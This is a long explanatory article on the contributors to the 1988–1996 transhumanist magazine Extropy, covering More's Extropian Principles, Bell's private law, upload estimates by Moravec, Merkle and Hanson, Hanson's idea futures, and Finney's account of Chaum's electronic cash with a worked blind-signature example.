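# The writers of Extropy magazine: what they contributed and what they did afterwards

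## The magazine and its editors, Max More and Tom Bell

*Extropy* was a small American magazine about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the current limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Max More and Tom W. Bell, who both studied philosophy at the University of Southern California, started it in 1988, and More published the seventeenth and last issue in 1996. Its writers wrote about artificial intelligence, electronic money, cryonics (preserving the dead at very low temperatures) and molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). More and Bell also gave the magazine a strongly libertarian outlook, because they wanted people to be free to remake themselves as they pleased without government interference. Followers of this version of transhumanism called themselves Extropians.

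The magazine's title means the opposite of entropy, and refers to a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* credits the word to "T.O. Morrow", Bell's pen name, in January 1988. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* cites an earlier use in Diane Duane's 1983 Star Trek novel *The Wounded Sky*. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined extropy as "a measure of" intelligence, energy, experience and several other things, although nobody could ever quantify it. The institute later called it a metaphor and conceded that the older definitions may have misled people.

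### From fifty photocopies to issue 17

More (2001) recalled in *Re-crafting the extropian image*, a message to the Extropians email list, that he and Bell made 50 photocopies of the first issue and gave them to whoever would take them. The magazine's early subtitle, "Vaccine for Future Shock", later became "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought". Reboil's *Extropy* lists pieces by Bell on love as a contractual relation and by More on psychedelics in issue 3, and "In Praise of the Devil" and an introduction to neural networks in issue 4. By 1993 the magazine looked quite different. Issue 10, catalogued in Neural's *Extropy n.2*, had 47 pages, with articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the programmer Hal Finney.

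More sold the later issues through distributors and found getting them to pay "a major pain". He could not pay his writers. *Wired* had launched with advertisements on the sides of Los Angeles buses, and More thought the difference between the two magazines' fortunes was due more to money than to readability. In March 1997 he announced in *Extropy Institute information* that the magazine would move to the web with issue 18, due that July, but the numbered print run stops at 17. The institute's paid membership peaked while the magazine was coming out and had not recovered by 2001. The back issues then became hard to find, until Deku-shrub pieced most of them together online in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (2017).

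Both editors wrote under two surnames. Max More signed himself Max T. O'Connor up to issue 5 and More from issue 6, in 1990, the year he legally changed his name. Bell mostly used his own name in print, but he signed an article in issue 12 as Tom Morrow and posted to the email list as T.O. Morrow, a pun on "tomorrow". Bell wrote the editorials in issues 3 to 5, and More wrote them afterwards, while Bell went to law school in Chicago. Bell stayed involved with the magazine, and when More (1996) thanked the people behind issue 17 in *EXTROPY Journal*, he named Morrow as both Politics Editor and Puzzles Editor.

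Extropy Institute began in 1992, the date More (1997) gives in *Extropy Institute*. More announced the launch in issue 9 of the magazine, which came out between issue 8, dated winter 1991–92, and issue 10, dated 1993. He was signing himself Executive Director by 7 August 1992, the date on a set of principles that the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted. Two other sources give earlier dates for the institute. Its own FAQ gives 1988, which is when the magazine began, and the Lifeboat Foundation's retrospective gives 1990.

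The institute was a tax-exempt educational body that charged American members $30 a year in 1997. It ran a series of conferences called Extro; the second, in Santa Monica in June 1995, had the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as keynote speaker. It also ran the Extropians email list, which had started in 1991, before the institute existed. The list drew in many people who never wrote for the magazine, and later readers often confuse the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, who later founded an institute for AI research, was active on the list, but Reboil's contents for issues 2 to 17 include no article by him. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), he asked the list's members how Extropy Institute had found its founders, funders and volunteers, adding that they could surely guess why he wanted to know.

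### More's transhumanism and the Extropian Principles

More's best-known article, "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy", appeared in issue 6. He defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies "that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". It shared humanism's respect for reason and science, commitment to progress and concern with this life instead of a next one, but differed in expecting science and technology to alter human nature itself. In his later essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More gives a different wording as his 1990 definition, about continuing and accelerating the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form.

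The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" before More, as the title of an essay in the 1950s. Extropy Institute distinguished the two men's views by saying that Huxley wrote of "man remaining man", while More wanted people to become something else. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the institute also acknowledged that Huxley alluded to a new species. More added a programme and a group of people who meant to act on it.

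The programme took the form of a short list that he kept rewriting. Issue 5 had contained an "Extropian Declaration" by both editors. More alone signed "The Extropian Principles" in issue 6, version 2.0 in issue 9 and version 2.5 in issue 11. Version 2.5, which the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy* reproduces, came with a mnemonic, BEST DO IT SO:

- Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and expansion into the universe without end.
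- Self-Transformation: continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement, including changes to body and brain.
- Dynamic Optimism: positive expectations as a spur to action, as against both blind faith and pessimism.
- Intelligent Technology: applying science creatively to get past natural limits.
- Spontaneous Order: a preference for social arrangements that nobody designs from above.

In the August 1992 version of the first principle, More called for "personal power"; by version 2.5 he had replaced this with "effectiveness". In issue 10 he published an article on the second principle, "Technological Self-Transformation: Expanding Personal Extropy", which took up about ten of the issue's 47 pages. His related essay from the same decade, *From Human to Posthuman*, opens with Nietzsche's line that man is something to be overcome.

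Four of the five principles concern what a person should want or do. The fifth, where More's and Bell's interests overlap, is a claim about how societies work.

### Spontaneous order and law without a state

More made the case for the fifth principle in *Order Without Orderers* (issue 7, 1991). He took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had distinguished orders that someone designs, such as a car or a company's legal structure, from orders that grow without a designer, such as a language. More argued that people overlook undesigned orders for three reasons. These orders can be far more complex than any one mind could plan. They consist of abstract relations, so people need a theory to see them. And they have no purpose, although they let any number of people pursue their own.

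His main example was the market. A central planner would need knowledge that producers often cannot put into words, and the economy would have changed by the time the statistics came in. Prices solve this problem by passing on what each person needs to know without anybody having to know everything. He then found the same pattern in biological evolution, in neural networks, in the cellular automaton Game of Life and in proposals to let computer programs bid for memory. He thought socialists and religious believers both make the mistake of seeing order and inferring that somebody is in charge. He suggested that this was why so many Extropians were both atheists and free-marketeers.

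He then argued that governments should drop their controls on self-experimentation, starting with those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and that parents should decide their children's genetic make-up. He also thought longer lives would make people more honest, since anyone who expects to deal with the same neighbours for centuries has more to lose by cheating them.

The examples show that order can arise without a designer, but not that the result will be good for the people inside it. Evolution also produced parasites and ageing, and ageing is what More most wanted to abolish. He partly answered this objection by insisting that the rules have to be right, which for a market means rights over one's own person and property. But somebody has to define and enforce those rights. More expressly set aside the question of whether that takes a state, citing the economist David Friedman and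 an article by Bell in the same issue in a footnote.

In his article *Privately Produced Law* (1991), Bell argued that a state could contract out its army, police and mint and still be a state, as long as it kept control of the law. For him, the real test for a libertarian was therefore whether competing private suppliers could produce law.

He began with the history of the Anglo-Saxons, among whom groups of ten to twelve people pledged surety for one another's conduct and paid the fines of any member found guilty. The groups therefore had good reason to keep members in line and expel persistent offenders, and nobody would deal with a person who had no surety. Public assemblies heard the cases, and wrongdoers compensated their victims. At first, kings only helped weak plaintiffs bring strong defendants to court, for a surcharge. The surcharge made enforcement profitable, and over some centuries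 the kings took it over. Murder and theft became offences against the crown, and the fines went to the king. Victims then lost their reason to pursue offenders, so the state had to develop police powers to do it.

Bell then described how a modern version might work. Most contracts would name an arbitrator in advance. If yours does not and a dispute arises, you and the other party can still agree on a private court. A court known for bias will soon run out of customers. If the other party refuses because he expects to lose, you go to your legal insurer, which pays your claim and takes over the right to pursue him. Your insurer then arranges a hearing with his. If he loses, his insurer raises his premiums or drops him, and a credit bureau run by the insurance industry informs every other company.

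If he has no insurance, you should not have dealt with him, and your premiums rise because you did. Your insurer goes after him directly or sells the claim to a private police agency or a bounty hunter. Whoever catches him wants money, because punishment isn't profitable. They seize his assets or garnish his wages, and in the worst case they put him in a workhouse until he has paid the debt. Criminal cases follow the same course but reach the bounty hunters sooner.

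Customer demand would determine the content of the law. Each person would choose a court, but the other side would have to agree to it, and Bell expected this to push the courts towards a common code that forbids aggression against persons and property. His reason, taken from Friedman, was that people will pay more to be left alone than others will pay to push them around. War between rival legal firms would be rare because war is expensive, and a firm that cannot tax has to recover the cost from customers who can go elsewhere.

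Bell replied that if one of these firms did start to tax, it would have re-established a state, and the faults of states are no argument against private law. This is too quick, and he seems to have known it, because he went on to argue that a would-be tyrant would find no capital to seize and that many private agencies would demand damages from him and his servants. But by Bell's own account, royal law beat its rivals because it had taxes and force behind it, and he did not show why his insurers would hold out when the Anglo-Saxon surety groups had not. The industry's credit bureau is also a problem, because a body that can shut a person out of nearly all trade has much of the power that Bell wanted to take away from governments.

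Bell did cite what he considered the most sophisticated critique, by the law and economics scholars William Landes and Richard Posner. They held that private judges depend on state courts to enforce their decisions, produce too few precedents, and leave conflicting jurisdictions. Bell referred readers to the economist Bruce Benson for a reply, which rested partly on the law merchant, the customary law that medieval traders made for themselves. Bell was also more tentative than the article's tone suggests. In a note, he wrote that he did not consider himself an anarcho-capitalist, only someone who had yet to hear a convincing justification of the state.

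Bell's evidence that private law was already spreading came from commercial arbitration. The American Arbitration Association had reported 52,520 filings in 1989, up more than 36% on 1980. In 1999, Bell gave a figure of 62,423 for 1995. Filings grew by roughly 3% a year in both periods, which is healthy growth but not the "shooting skyward" he had hoped for. It also doesn't answer Landes and Posner, because state courts can enforce American arbitrators' awards.

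Finney, himself a member of the group, raised another objection in a 1997 message to the list. He pointed out that a market in law need not produce a libertarian society. If a large majority detests some liberty, as when other people's conduct offends a religious majority, a legal code that protects it may be prohibitively expensive. This challenges the premise that Bell had borrowed from Friedman, and it is hard to see a general answer, because how much people will pay to interfere with their neighbours varies a great deal from place to place.

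Bell's "Extropia: A Home For Our Hopes", in issue 8, proposed that Extropians form their own community. His abstract, which he posted to the list in 1998 under *Wanted: Extropia Article*, describes a place where they could live freely by their principles, and urges readers to start work on it at once, before apathy and doubt wore down their hopes. In a footnote to his own article, More imagined a similar community, an "Extropolis" in space that might take a few centuries to build. Bell's "The Last Free Place on Earth" followed in issue 12, which also carried Bill Eichman's practical article on colonising the ocean. In issue 15, More applied the idea of spontaneous order to money in an article on Hayek's proposal for private currencies.

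### The critics and a change of principle

More was willing to print awkward questions. Issue 13 included "Two Questions for Extropians" by Charles Platt, along with More's response. He had reviewed Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* in issue 8. Outsiders criticized the politics. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described a group that wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Goertzel did not oppose the technology, but he doubted that libertarian politics was the way to reach it.

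The sociologist James Hughes developed the political criticism furthest, in essays from the early 2000s and in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hughes shared the Extropians' hopes for human enhancement but disagreed with them about the role of the state. He thought people would need democratic government to ensure that the new technologies were safe and did not go only to those who could afford them. He called his position democratic transhumanism.

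In what reads like a reply, Extropy Institute wrote in its FAQ that socialist transhumanists sometimes call themselves democratic when they mean to use government power to force everyone into their own notion of equality. The institute said that Extropians could not be Stalinists, socialists, fascists or theocrats, but it otherwise allowed a fair range of views. An Extropian might favour public money for basic research, some regulation, or government services where markets would do badly, while others might prefer to experiment with Bell's competing legal systems.

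This deals with compulsion but leaves Hughes's point about access largely unanswered. More's 1991 article had not helped with this, since it suggested removing education subsidies and welfare benefits that encourage larger families. The later Principles, of which there are seven, replaced Spontaneous Order with Self-Direction and Open Society, which favours the rule of law and decentralised power. The institute also dropped the word "Extropianism", saying that isms tend to harden into dogma. The Extropians eventually became less doctrinaire than they appear in the magazine, though the FAQ doesn't show how much of their early programme was about doing without the state.

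### What the two editors did next

More finished his doctorate in 1995 with a dissertation on personal identity, *The Diachronic Self*, which dealt with the nature of death and with what continues in a person through great change. Both questions had practical importance for him. The Observer (1995) reported that while at Oxford he had been the first person in Europe to sign up for cryonic suspension with the American firm Alcor. He was president and chief executive of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation from 2010 to 2020. During those years he and Natasha Vita-More, the art director of issue 17, edited *The Transhumanist Reader*, in which they describe Alcor as the world's leading cryonics organisation.

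Extropy Institute closed in 2006, after its board judged its mission essentially complete. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* noted that the institute had formally avoided any political philosophy but attracted a distinctly libertarian following, and that it planned to keep promoting the "proactionary principle". This was More's answer to the precautionary principle, under which a new technology should wait until its backers can show that it is safe. More wanted regulators to consider the harm of blocking a technology as well as the risk of allowing it. He has taken the same position on AI. In 2023, after Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to training the largest models, More wrote against a pause.

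Bell took his law degree at Chicago in 1993, practised in Silicon Valley and Washington, and directed telecommunications and technology studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He then became a law professor at Chapman University in California. His subject has hardly changed since issue 7. In his book *Your Next Government?*, he expects nation states to lose ground to special economic zones, private residential communities and privately owned cities, much as mainframes lost ground to networked computers. This plan is more gradual than the one of 1991, when he looked forward to private law splitting the state's power asunder, because a government has to pass a law to create a special economic zone. He has also assembled Ulex, a legal code drawn largely from the published rules of private and international bodies, which a new community can adopt much as a programmer adopts open-source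 software.

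## Machine minds and uploaded brains: Hans Moravec, Robin Hanson and Ralph Merkle

In his principles, More urged people to change their bodies and brains without limit. Three of his contributors tried to work out where that would lead if uploading worked, meaning that a computer could run a person's mind by running a copy of the brain's working structure. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, thought uploaded people would lose out to artificial minds. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, calculated how large a computer they would need. Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who was retraining as an economist, asked what they would earn.

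### Moravec and the crowded universe

Moravec was already known for *Mind Children*, a 1988 book about robots as humanity's successors, which More reviewed in issue 2. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), which More printed in issue 10, Moravec argued that robots will settle space because human bodies are badly suited to it. He predicted that as empty territory runs out, the robots will have to compete by making better use of the matter they already hold, and will eventually turn all of it into computers.

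He then worked out how many people would fit. He estimated that a brain takes up fewer than 10¹⁵ bits and a simulated body and surroundings a thousand times more, so a city of a million people needs 10²⁴ bits. At 100 atoms per bit, the solar system's 10⁵⁶ or so atoms would store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities. A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars would hold 10⁴¹ cities. Moravec gave a figure of 10⁵¹ for the visible universe, but its 10¹¹ galaxies would hold 10⁵². The error remained when the paper was reprinted, but it doesn't affect his conclusion that there is plenty of room.

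Moravec imagined that uploaded humans and AIs would have to trade their work for memory and computing time. Humans would be at a disadvantage because a human mind needs a simulated body to stay sane and can only handle data represented as objects, such as a book or a treasure chest. Simulating the body and objects would take computing time that an AI doesn't use. To save computing time, humans would drop the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then start buying replacement thought processes from the AIs. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

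This follows only if everyone has to earn a living. An upload who owned enough memory outright could remain inefficient. The critic John Filiss pointed to a different weakness in *Uploading*. He quoted the line about no longer being human against Moravec's own theory of identity, in which a person is a pattern and survives as long as the pattern does. If the market gradually destroys the pattern, uploading only postpones the death it was meant to prevent.

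Moravec ended with his oddest claim, that the superminds of the far future will occasionally think about the human past, sometimes in such detail that the people they remember are alive again. Since this will happen many times over, he concluded that the present moment is almost certainly one of these replays, and most likely a replay of something that never happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his well-known simulation argument in 2003, ten years after issue 10. Whereas Moravec concluded that we are almost certainly in a simulation, Bostrom argued more carefully that one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach the ability to run such simulations, almost none that reach it want to use it, or we are almost certainly in one.

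The tone and premises of *Mind Children* had upset people. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought the book dangerous because Moravec treated the replacement of humanity as a success. Moravec's answer, reflected in his title, was that the machines were children who would carry on from their parents, though parents don't usually expect their children to outcompete them for resources.

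The mathematician Roger Penrose attacked the premise instead. He held that human understanding is not computation, and that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity would explain how the brain produces it. In that case an upload would not think at all. Hanson called this "extremely unlikely" in a footnote. Nobody has since found the physical effect that Penrose's account requires. Computers also now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and mathematical insight was his main example of what they could not do. These proofs don't refute his argument, which concerns what any formal system can prove, but they leave less for a non-computational process in the brain to explain.

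### Computing with time loops

Moravec's other article, *Time Travel and Computing* (1991), appeared in issue 9, two issues before Michael Price's piece on wormholes. Moravec supposed that physicists had built a component whose output arrives before its input, and asked what a computer could do with one.

A circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 produces a simple version of the grandfather paradox if its output is sent back in time to become its input. If the input is 1, the output is 0, so the input must have been 0. Moravec resolved this with quantum mechanics, which allows the signal to be an equal mixture of 1 and 0. The circuit turns that mixture into itself, so there is no contradiction.

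He then applied the loop to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A box receives a route. If the route is shorter than some limit, the box outputs it unchanged; otherwise it outputs the next route in a list. The machine sends the output back in time to become the input. Since the input and output must then be the same, only a route shorter than the limit is possible, and one appears as soon as the machine is switched on. The user lowers the limit until no answer appears, and the last answer found is the shortest route.

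A more elaborate chain of loops would play perfect chess, although Moravec thought nobody could look inside while it ran. He conceded that even these machines would not settle questions that need an infinite search. One of his examples was Fermat's last theorem, which he considered a good candidate for an unprovable truth, but which Andrew Wiles proved within a few years.

In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and John Watrous showed that, on the physicist David Deutsch's model of time travel, a computer with such a loop could solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A quantum computer with a loop could solve no more. These problems include the travelling salesman problem and, if the rules cap the length of a game, chess on boards of any size. Moravec was therefore about right on what the loops could do, though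 his sealed boxes are unnecessary.

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec proposed extending social security to everybody once robots had taken people's jobs. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a Pittsburgh company whose driverless vehicles move goods around factories and warehouses.

### Merkle's sums

Moravec gave the size of a brain in one line, while Merkle explained his reasoning in "Uploading Consciousness", in issue 11. He argued that the brain is a material object and that computers can model the physics of material objects, so a computer can model a brain. He had been asking how large the computer would need to be since *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), an article for a nanotechnology newsletter.

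He began with the largest estimate and worked down. Recording the position and type of an atom takes about 100 bits, and the brain has some 10²⁶ atoms, which makes 10²⁸ bits. But a whole protein molecule has a standard shape, so 150 bits are enough to record its type, position and orientation. Describing each connection between nerve cells takes fewer bits still, since 10¹⁵ of these synapses at 100 bits each come to 10¹⁷ bits.

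The lowest figure came from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were later tested on what they remembered. He compared their scores with those of people new to the material, and found that they had retained about two bits a second from each kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to a little over 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The figure includes only what such tests can measure, which leaves out skills like riding a bicycle. Merkle settled on 10¹⁸ bits to be safe.

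Merkle estimated the brain's speed in three ways. Counting synapses and multiplying by ten impulses a second gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scaling up from the retina, whose workings are better understood, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴. The third method is based on energy. The brain has about 10 watts available for useful work, and moving a nerve impulse one millimetre, roughly the distance between synapses, uses about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the brain can perform only about 3 × 10¹² such steps a second. Merkle suspected the true figure was near the bottom of the range, but again used the top figure.

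Hanson collected several of these estimates in *Lillipution Uploads* (1992), an internet post that he later reworked for issue 14. The Moravec speed below comes from the original post.

| | Memory in bits | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | under 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Hanson | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

Merkle expected a computer of this capacity to fit into a cubic centimetre early in the twenty-first century. The fastest AI chips now more or less reach the required speed, at around 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second, but the memory, 10¹⁸ bits or 125 petabytes, still fills several racks of hard drives. Describing a brain in enough detail is now a bigger obstacle than storage. Researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each cell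 behaves.

Merkle also considered the objection that any model will drift away from the original. He agreed, but pointed out that a beer or a night's sleep changes a person's behaviour too, and saw little reason to worry if the model's errors were smaller than that. This seems a good answer. He was less convincing on whether the upload would be you, because his test was to ask it, and an accurate copy would say yes whether or not it was the same person.

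The article ends with advice to have yourself frozen if you die too early. Merkle took this further at Extropy Institute's first conference. His paper *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (1994) treats freezing damage as a kind of code, from which a future doctor might recover the original brain as a codebreaker recovers a message. As a student in the 1970s, Merkle had helped invent public-key cryptography, and his "Merkle trees", a way of checking large amounts of data for tampering, are now part of Bitcoin. After reporting on a nanotechnology conference for issue 17, he left Xerox for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and then taught at Georgia Tech. He has served for many years on the board of Alcor, the cryonics organisation that More later ran.

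### Hanson and the price of a copied lawyer

Hanson spent the 1980s on machine learning at Lockheed and then worked on statistics at NASA until 1993, when he moved to the California Institute of Technology. He wrote for *Extropy* on several subjects, including wormhole warfare and automated defence in issue 12. His best-known article is *If Uploads Come First* (1994), from issue 13.

Hanson assumed that designing a mind is so hard that computers will match the brain's power long before anyone can write software to match its intelligence. People might still learn how small parts of the brain behave, scan a whole brain and simulate it on a computer. He compared this with moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

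Once an upload exists, it can be copied as easily as any other software, and Hanson thought this mattered more than immortality or speed. His example was a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more of her, and who will agree to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose, using invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that a copy needs $10,000 a year for its hardware, its electricity and a life it considers tolerable. A lender will pay for the copy's brain and body because the copy can repay the loan out of the difference. Lenders will keep funding copies until there are so many that the wage has fallen to nearly $10,000.

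Most uploads might refuse to do this, but if a few agree and the rest can't stop them, the wage still falls to about the lowest that any capable upload will accept. Many of the lawyers left in work are then copies of that one person. Selection also favors people who "value life even when life is hard" and who think of the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Hanson expected uploads to give up any pleasure that cost more than it added to their earnings, but he did not expect them to become as poor as possible, since a worker too poor to be productive can't pay for more copies.

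Some uploads might have bodies. Hanson calculated that a human figure 7 millimetres tall could carry a brain fast enough to control its movements, which would be about 260 times faster than ours. He estimated that it would use 16 watts and "glow like Tinkerbell". This is plausible because a body that size has only about 25 square millimetres of skin. In his 1992 version, Hanson estimated the heat at 56 watts with the processors at full speed. The heat falls with the square of the speed, so an overheated upload could cool down by thinking more slowly.

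Hanson nevertheless opposed a ban. He argued that some country would develop uploads anyway, and by then computers would be cheaper, so the change would come more suddenly and copies of the first few dozen people to upload could fill most of the world's jobs. He also expected total wealth to rise, so that anyone who owned a share of it could stop working and still get richer. If politicians had to act, he thought they should tax uploads and compensate the losers.

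The weak point is ownership, because most people's wealth is mainly their ability to work, which would lose its value. Hanson saw this and advised readers to buy mutual funds, but that is little use to people with nothing to invest.

James Hughes criticised the scenario in *Citizen Cyborg*, calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia". In 2006 he and Hanson debated it by email, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange. Hughes wanted a basic income, limits on copying, and labour laws for uploads, such as a rule reserving 30% of their computing time for their own use. Hanson replied that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists start with the case of little regulation because it is the simplest. He also asked whom Hughes wanted to help, since a million copies of one lawyer could be counted as a million poor people or as one very rich family, and either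 way the copies might need far less to live on than a human with no job. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor, whatever they were made of, but admitted he found the question of copies troubling.

Hanson was right that nobody could raise these wages much without preventing most of the uploads from existing. He thought regulation might at best raise them from one dollar a year to ten. He counted the loss of those uploads against regulation, because he believes that creating lives worth living is good even if they are poor ones. Hughes thought people who don't yet exist have no claim on us, and for anyone who agrees with him, a limit on copying is an ordinary population policy. The science-fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the exchange, agreed with Hanson's analysis but thought taxes on rapid copying could favour uploads who invest in a few well-prepared offspring.

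Hanson's premise that uploads would come first has held up less well than his economics, since by 2026 AI is plainly ahead of uploading. He had assumed that building an AI meant designing a mind, while copying a brain didn't require understanding it. But machine learning also lets engineers build AI without that understanding, by training large networks on what people have written, and they have only a partial idea of how the results work. Hanson partly foresaw this. He wrote in one footnote that existing hardware might already be good enough for a slow "A.I. contract lawyer", and in another that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. His argument about copying applies even more strongly to AI, since people can copy an AI whether or not it finds its life worth living.

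Hanson expanded the article into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is an emulated brain. Splice Today's *Hanson* (2016) reported that he expected ems in about a century. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University in Virginia, granted his assumptions about the technology in a review for Econlib (2016) but complained that his reasoning from them wasn't rigorous. Hanson has been an economist at the university since 1999. He has remained more sceptical than most futurists about how soon AI will replace human workers, and in 2023 he suggested, much like Moravec, that we think of advanced AIs as our descendants.

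### Idea futures

Hanson's most influential article was an earlier one, *Idea Futures*, published in issue 8. In it he complained that experts gain more from being fashionable than from being right. He proposed what are now called prediction markets, in which people bet on disputed questions and the price is treated as society's best estimate.

His example was a coupon worth $1 if a person landed on Mars by 2020. A bank takes a dollar and issues two coupons, one that pays if there is a landing and one that pays if there isn't. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of them will win. Suppose the first sells for 23 cents, and you think the chance of a landing is 40%. You buy 100 for $23, expecting them to be worth $40 on average. If enough people agree with you, their buying pushes the price up towards 40 cents, and anybody can read the new odds without placing a bet. Nobody landed on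 Mars by 2020, so you would have lost your $23 to whoever had paid $77 for the other side.

Hanson proposed using a lottery when a question would be too expensive to settle. Suppose the coupons are worth $10,000 in total, their holders will give up at most a tenth of that to pay for judging, and an investigation costs $10,000. The bank enters the whole sum in a lottery with a one in ten chance of multiplying it by ten. If it wins, a tenth of the $100,000 pays the judges. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs to judge the question. On average the holders lose only the tenth they had agreed to give up, so they still have a reason to bet honestly.

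He illustrated the scheme with a story about Pat Thgisni ("insight" backwards), a student with a theory about neutrinos that his professor won't read. Pat bets on himself. His university quietly bets against him to placate a senator, and the odds fall to 2%. But the university's money attracts speculators, who hire graduate students to check the calculation, and Pat makes $700,000. The university's attempt to rig the market therefore pays for the research that defeats it. This can happen only if somebody can answer the question for less than the prize. Pat's theory was based on a real claim by the physicist Joseph Weber, which later experiments failed to confirm.

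In *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson credited the economist Edward Leamer with an earlier, similar "half-baked scheme". Hanson worked out the details and kept working on the idea. An appendix to the article describes an automatic trader that always offers a price, so a market can work with very few people in it. For a yes-or-no question, its suggested price curve has the same form as the logarithmic market scoring rule, which he later developed for such markets and for which economists know him best.

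Gambling laws ruled out real money, so the first version used play money. Sean Morgan, Mark James and a group of programmers and scientists in Calgary built it as a website, which won the top prize for websites at Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival, in 1995. Duane Hewitt described the site that year in "Idea Futures on the Web", in issue 16 of *Extropy*. Hanson later wrote on his *Idea Futures* page that it had over 1,500 players and 200 questions. He also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a more serious attempt meant to forecast events in the Middle East. The Pentagon dropped the project in 2003, the day after senators accused it of taking bets on terrorism.

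Prediction markets eventually attracted real money. Kalshi, which operates under American financial regulation, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, now handle billions of dollars' worth of trades a month. News organisations quote their odds on elections, much as Hanson had hoped. But most of Kalshi's business is sport. In 1991 Hanson had noted that British bookmakers took bets on flying saucers and Moon landings mainly to get into the newspapers, hoping that new customers would move on to football. That has not changed much as the markets have grown, and the scientific disputes he most wanted to settle still attract little money.

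Merkle wanted to take the idea further, and in 2016 he proposed a form of democracy in which citizens would say once a year how satisfied they were with their lives. A prediction market would estimate how each proposed law would change the total, and software would pass the laws expected to raise it.

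## Private money, contracts and automated enforcement: Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Mark Miller

Bell's private courts would have needed a way for customers to pay each other without a government watching, and a way to make strangers in different countries keep their agreements. Two members of the cypherpunks, an email group formed in 1992 to defend privacy with cryptography, wrote about these problems in *Extropy*. Hal Finney, who worked on the encryption program PGP, explained private electronic money, and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, explained self-enforcing contracts. The software designer Mark Miller wanted to give a free society better ways to notice its mistakes.

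### Electronic cash

In *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash* (issue 10), Finney argued that electronic payments need not leave a record of who paid whom. Many people who worried about databases wanted a law to stop companies from using information collected for one purpose for another. Finney thought such a law would be nearly impossible to enforce and that governments would exempt themselves from it, starting with the tax office. The European Union later adopted much the same rule. Enforcement has been patchy, but some fines have been very large, so Finney was too pessimistic about enforcement.

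He preferred a system in which nobody collects the information. David Chaum, an American cryptographer working in Amsterdam, had designed one with three layers. The first is public-key encryption, which lets anybody lock a message that only the recipient can open. The second hides who is writing to whom. You put your letter inside a second envelope and send it to a forwarding service, or "mix", which removes your name and sends on the inner letter. If you use a chain of mixes, only one has to be honest. You can also enclose your address in a form that only the mix can read, so people can reply without learning who you are.

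The third layer is the money, which a bank issues as digitally signed messages, or notes, each with a serial number. But if the bank knows a note's number when you withdraw it, it will recognise the note when a shop deposits it. Chaum's solution was the blind signature, which lets the bank sign a note without seeing its number. Finney considered the mathematics too complex for the magazine, but an example with small numbers can show how it works.

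Suppose the bank does all its arithmetic modulo 55, so it divides every result by 55 and keeps the remainder. It signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 27. Anyone can reverse this by cubing the signature, because 3 × 27 is one more than a multiple of 40, and 40 is (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), where 5 and 11 are the prime factors of 55. The customer chooses 7 as the coin's number and hides it with a random factor, 3.

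| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Customer hides the coin | 7 × 3³ = 189 | 24 |
| Bank signs what it receives | 24²⁷ | 29 |
| Customer removes the factor | 29 × 37 = 1,073 | 28 |
| Anyone checks the signature | 28³ = 21,952 | 7 |

Multiplying by 37 here is equivalent to dividing by 3, since 3 × 37 leaves a remainder of 1. The customer now has a coin, 7, with a valid signature, 28. When the bank signed, it saw only 24 and 29, and any usable coin number could have produced 24 with the right factor. So when a shop deposits the coin, the bank can confirm its own signature but can't tell which customer withdrew it.

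A real bank would use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 55 and work out the secret power. It would also require coin numbers to follow a recognisable pattern. Otherwise a forger could start from 28, cube it, and present 7 as a coin signed by the bank. And since the bank can't read what it is signing, it needs a different key for each denomination, or a customer could get a $100 note signed by claiming it was a $1 note.

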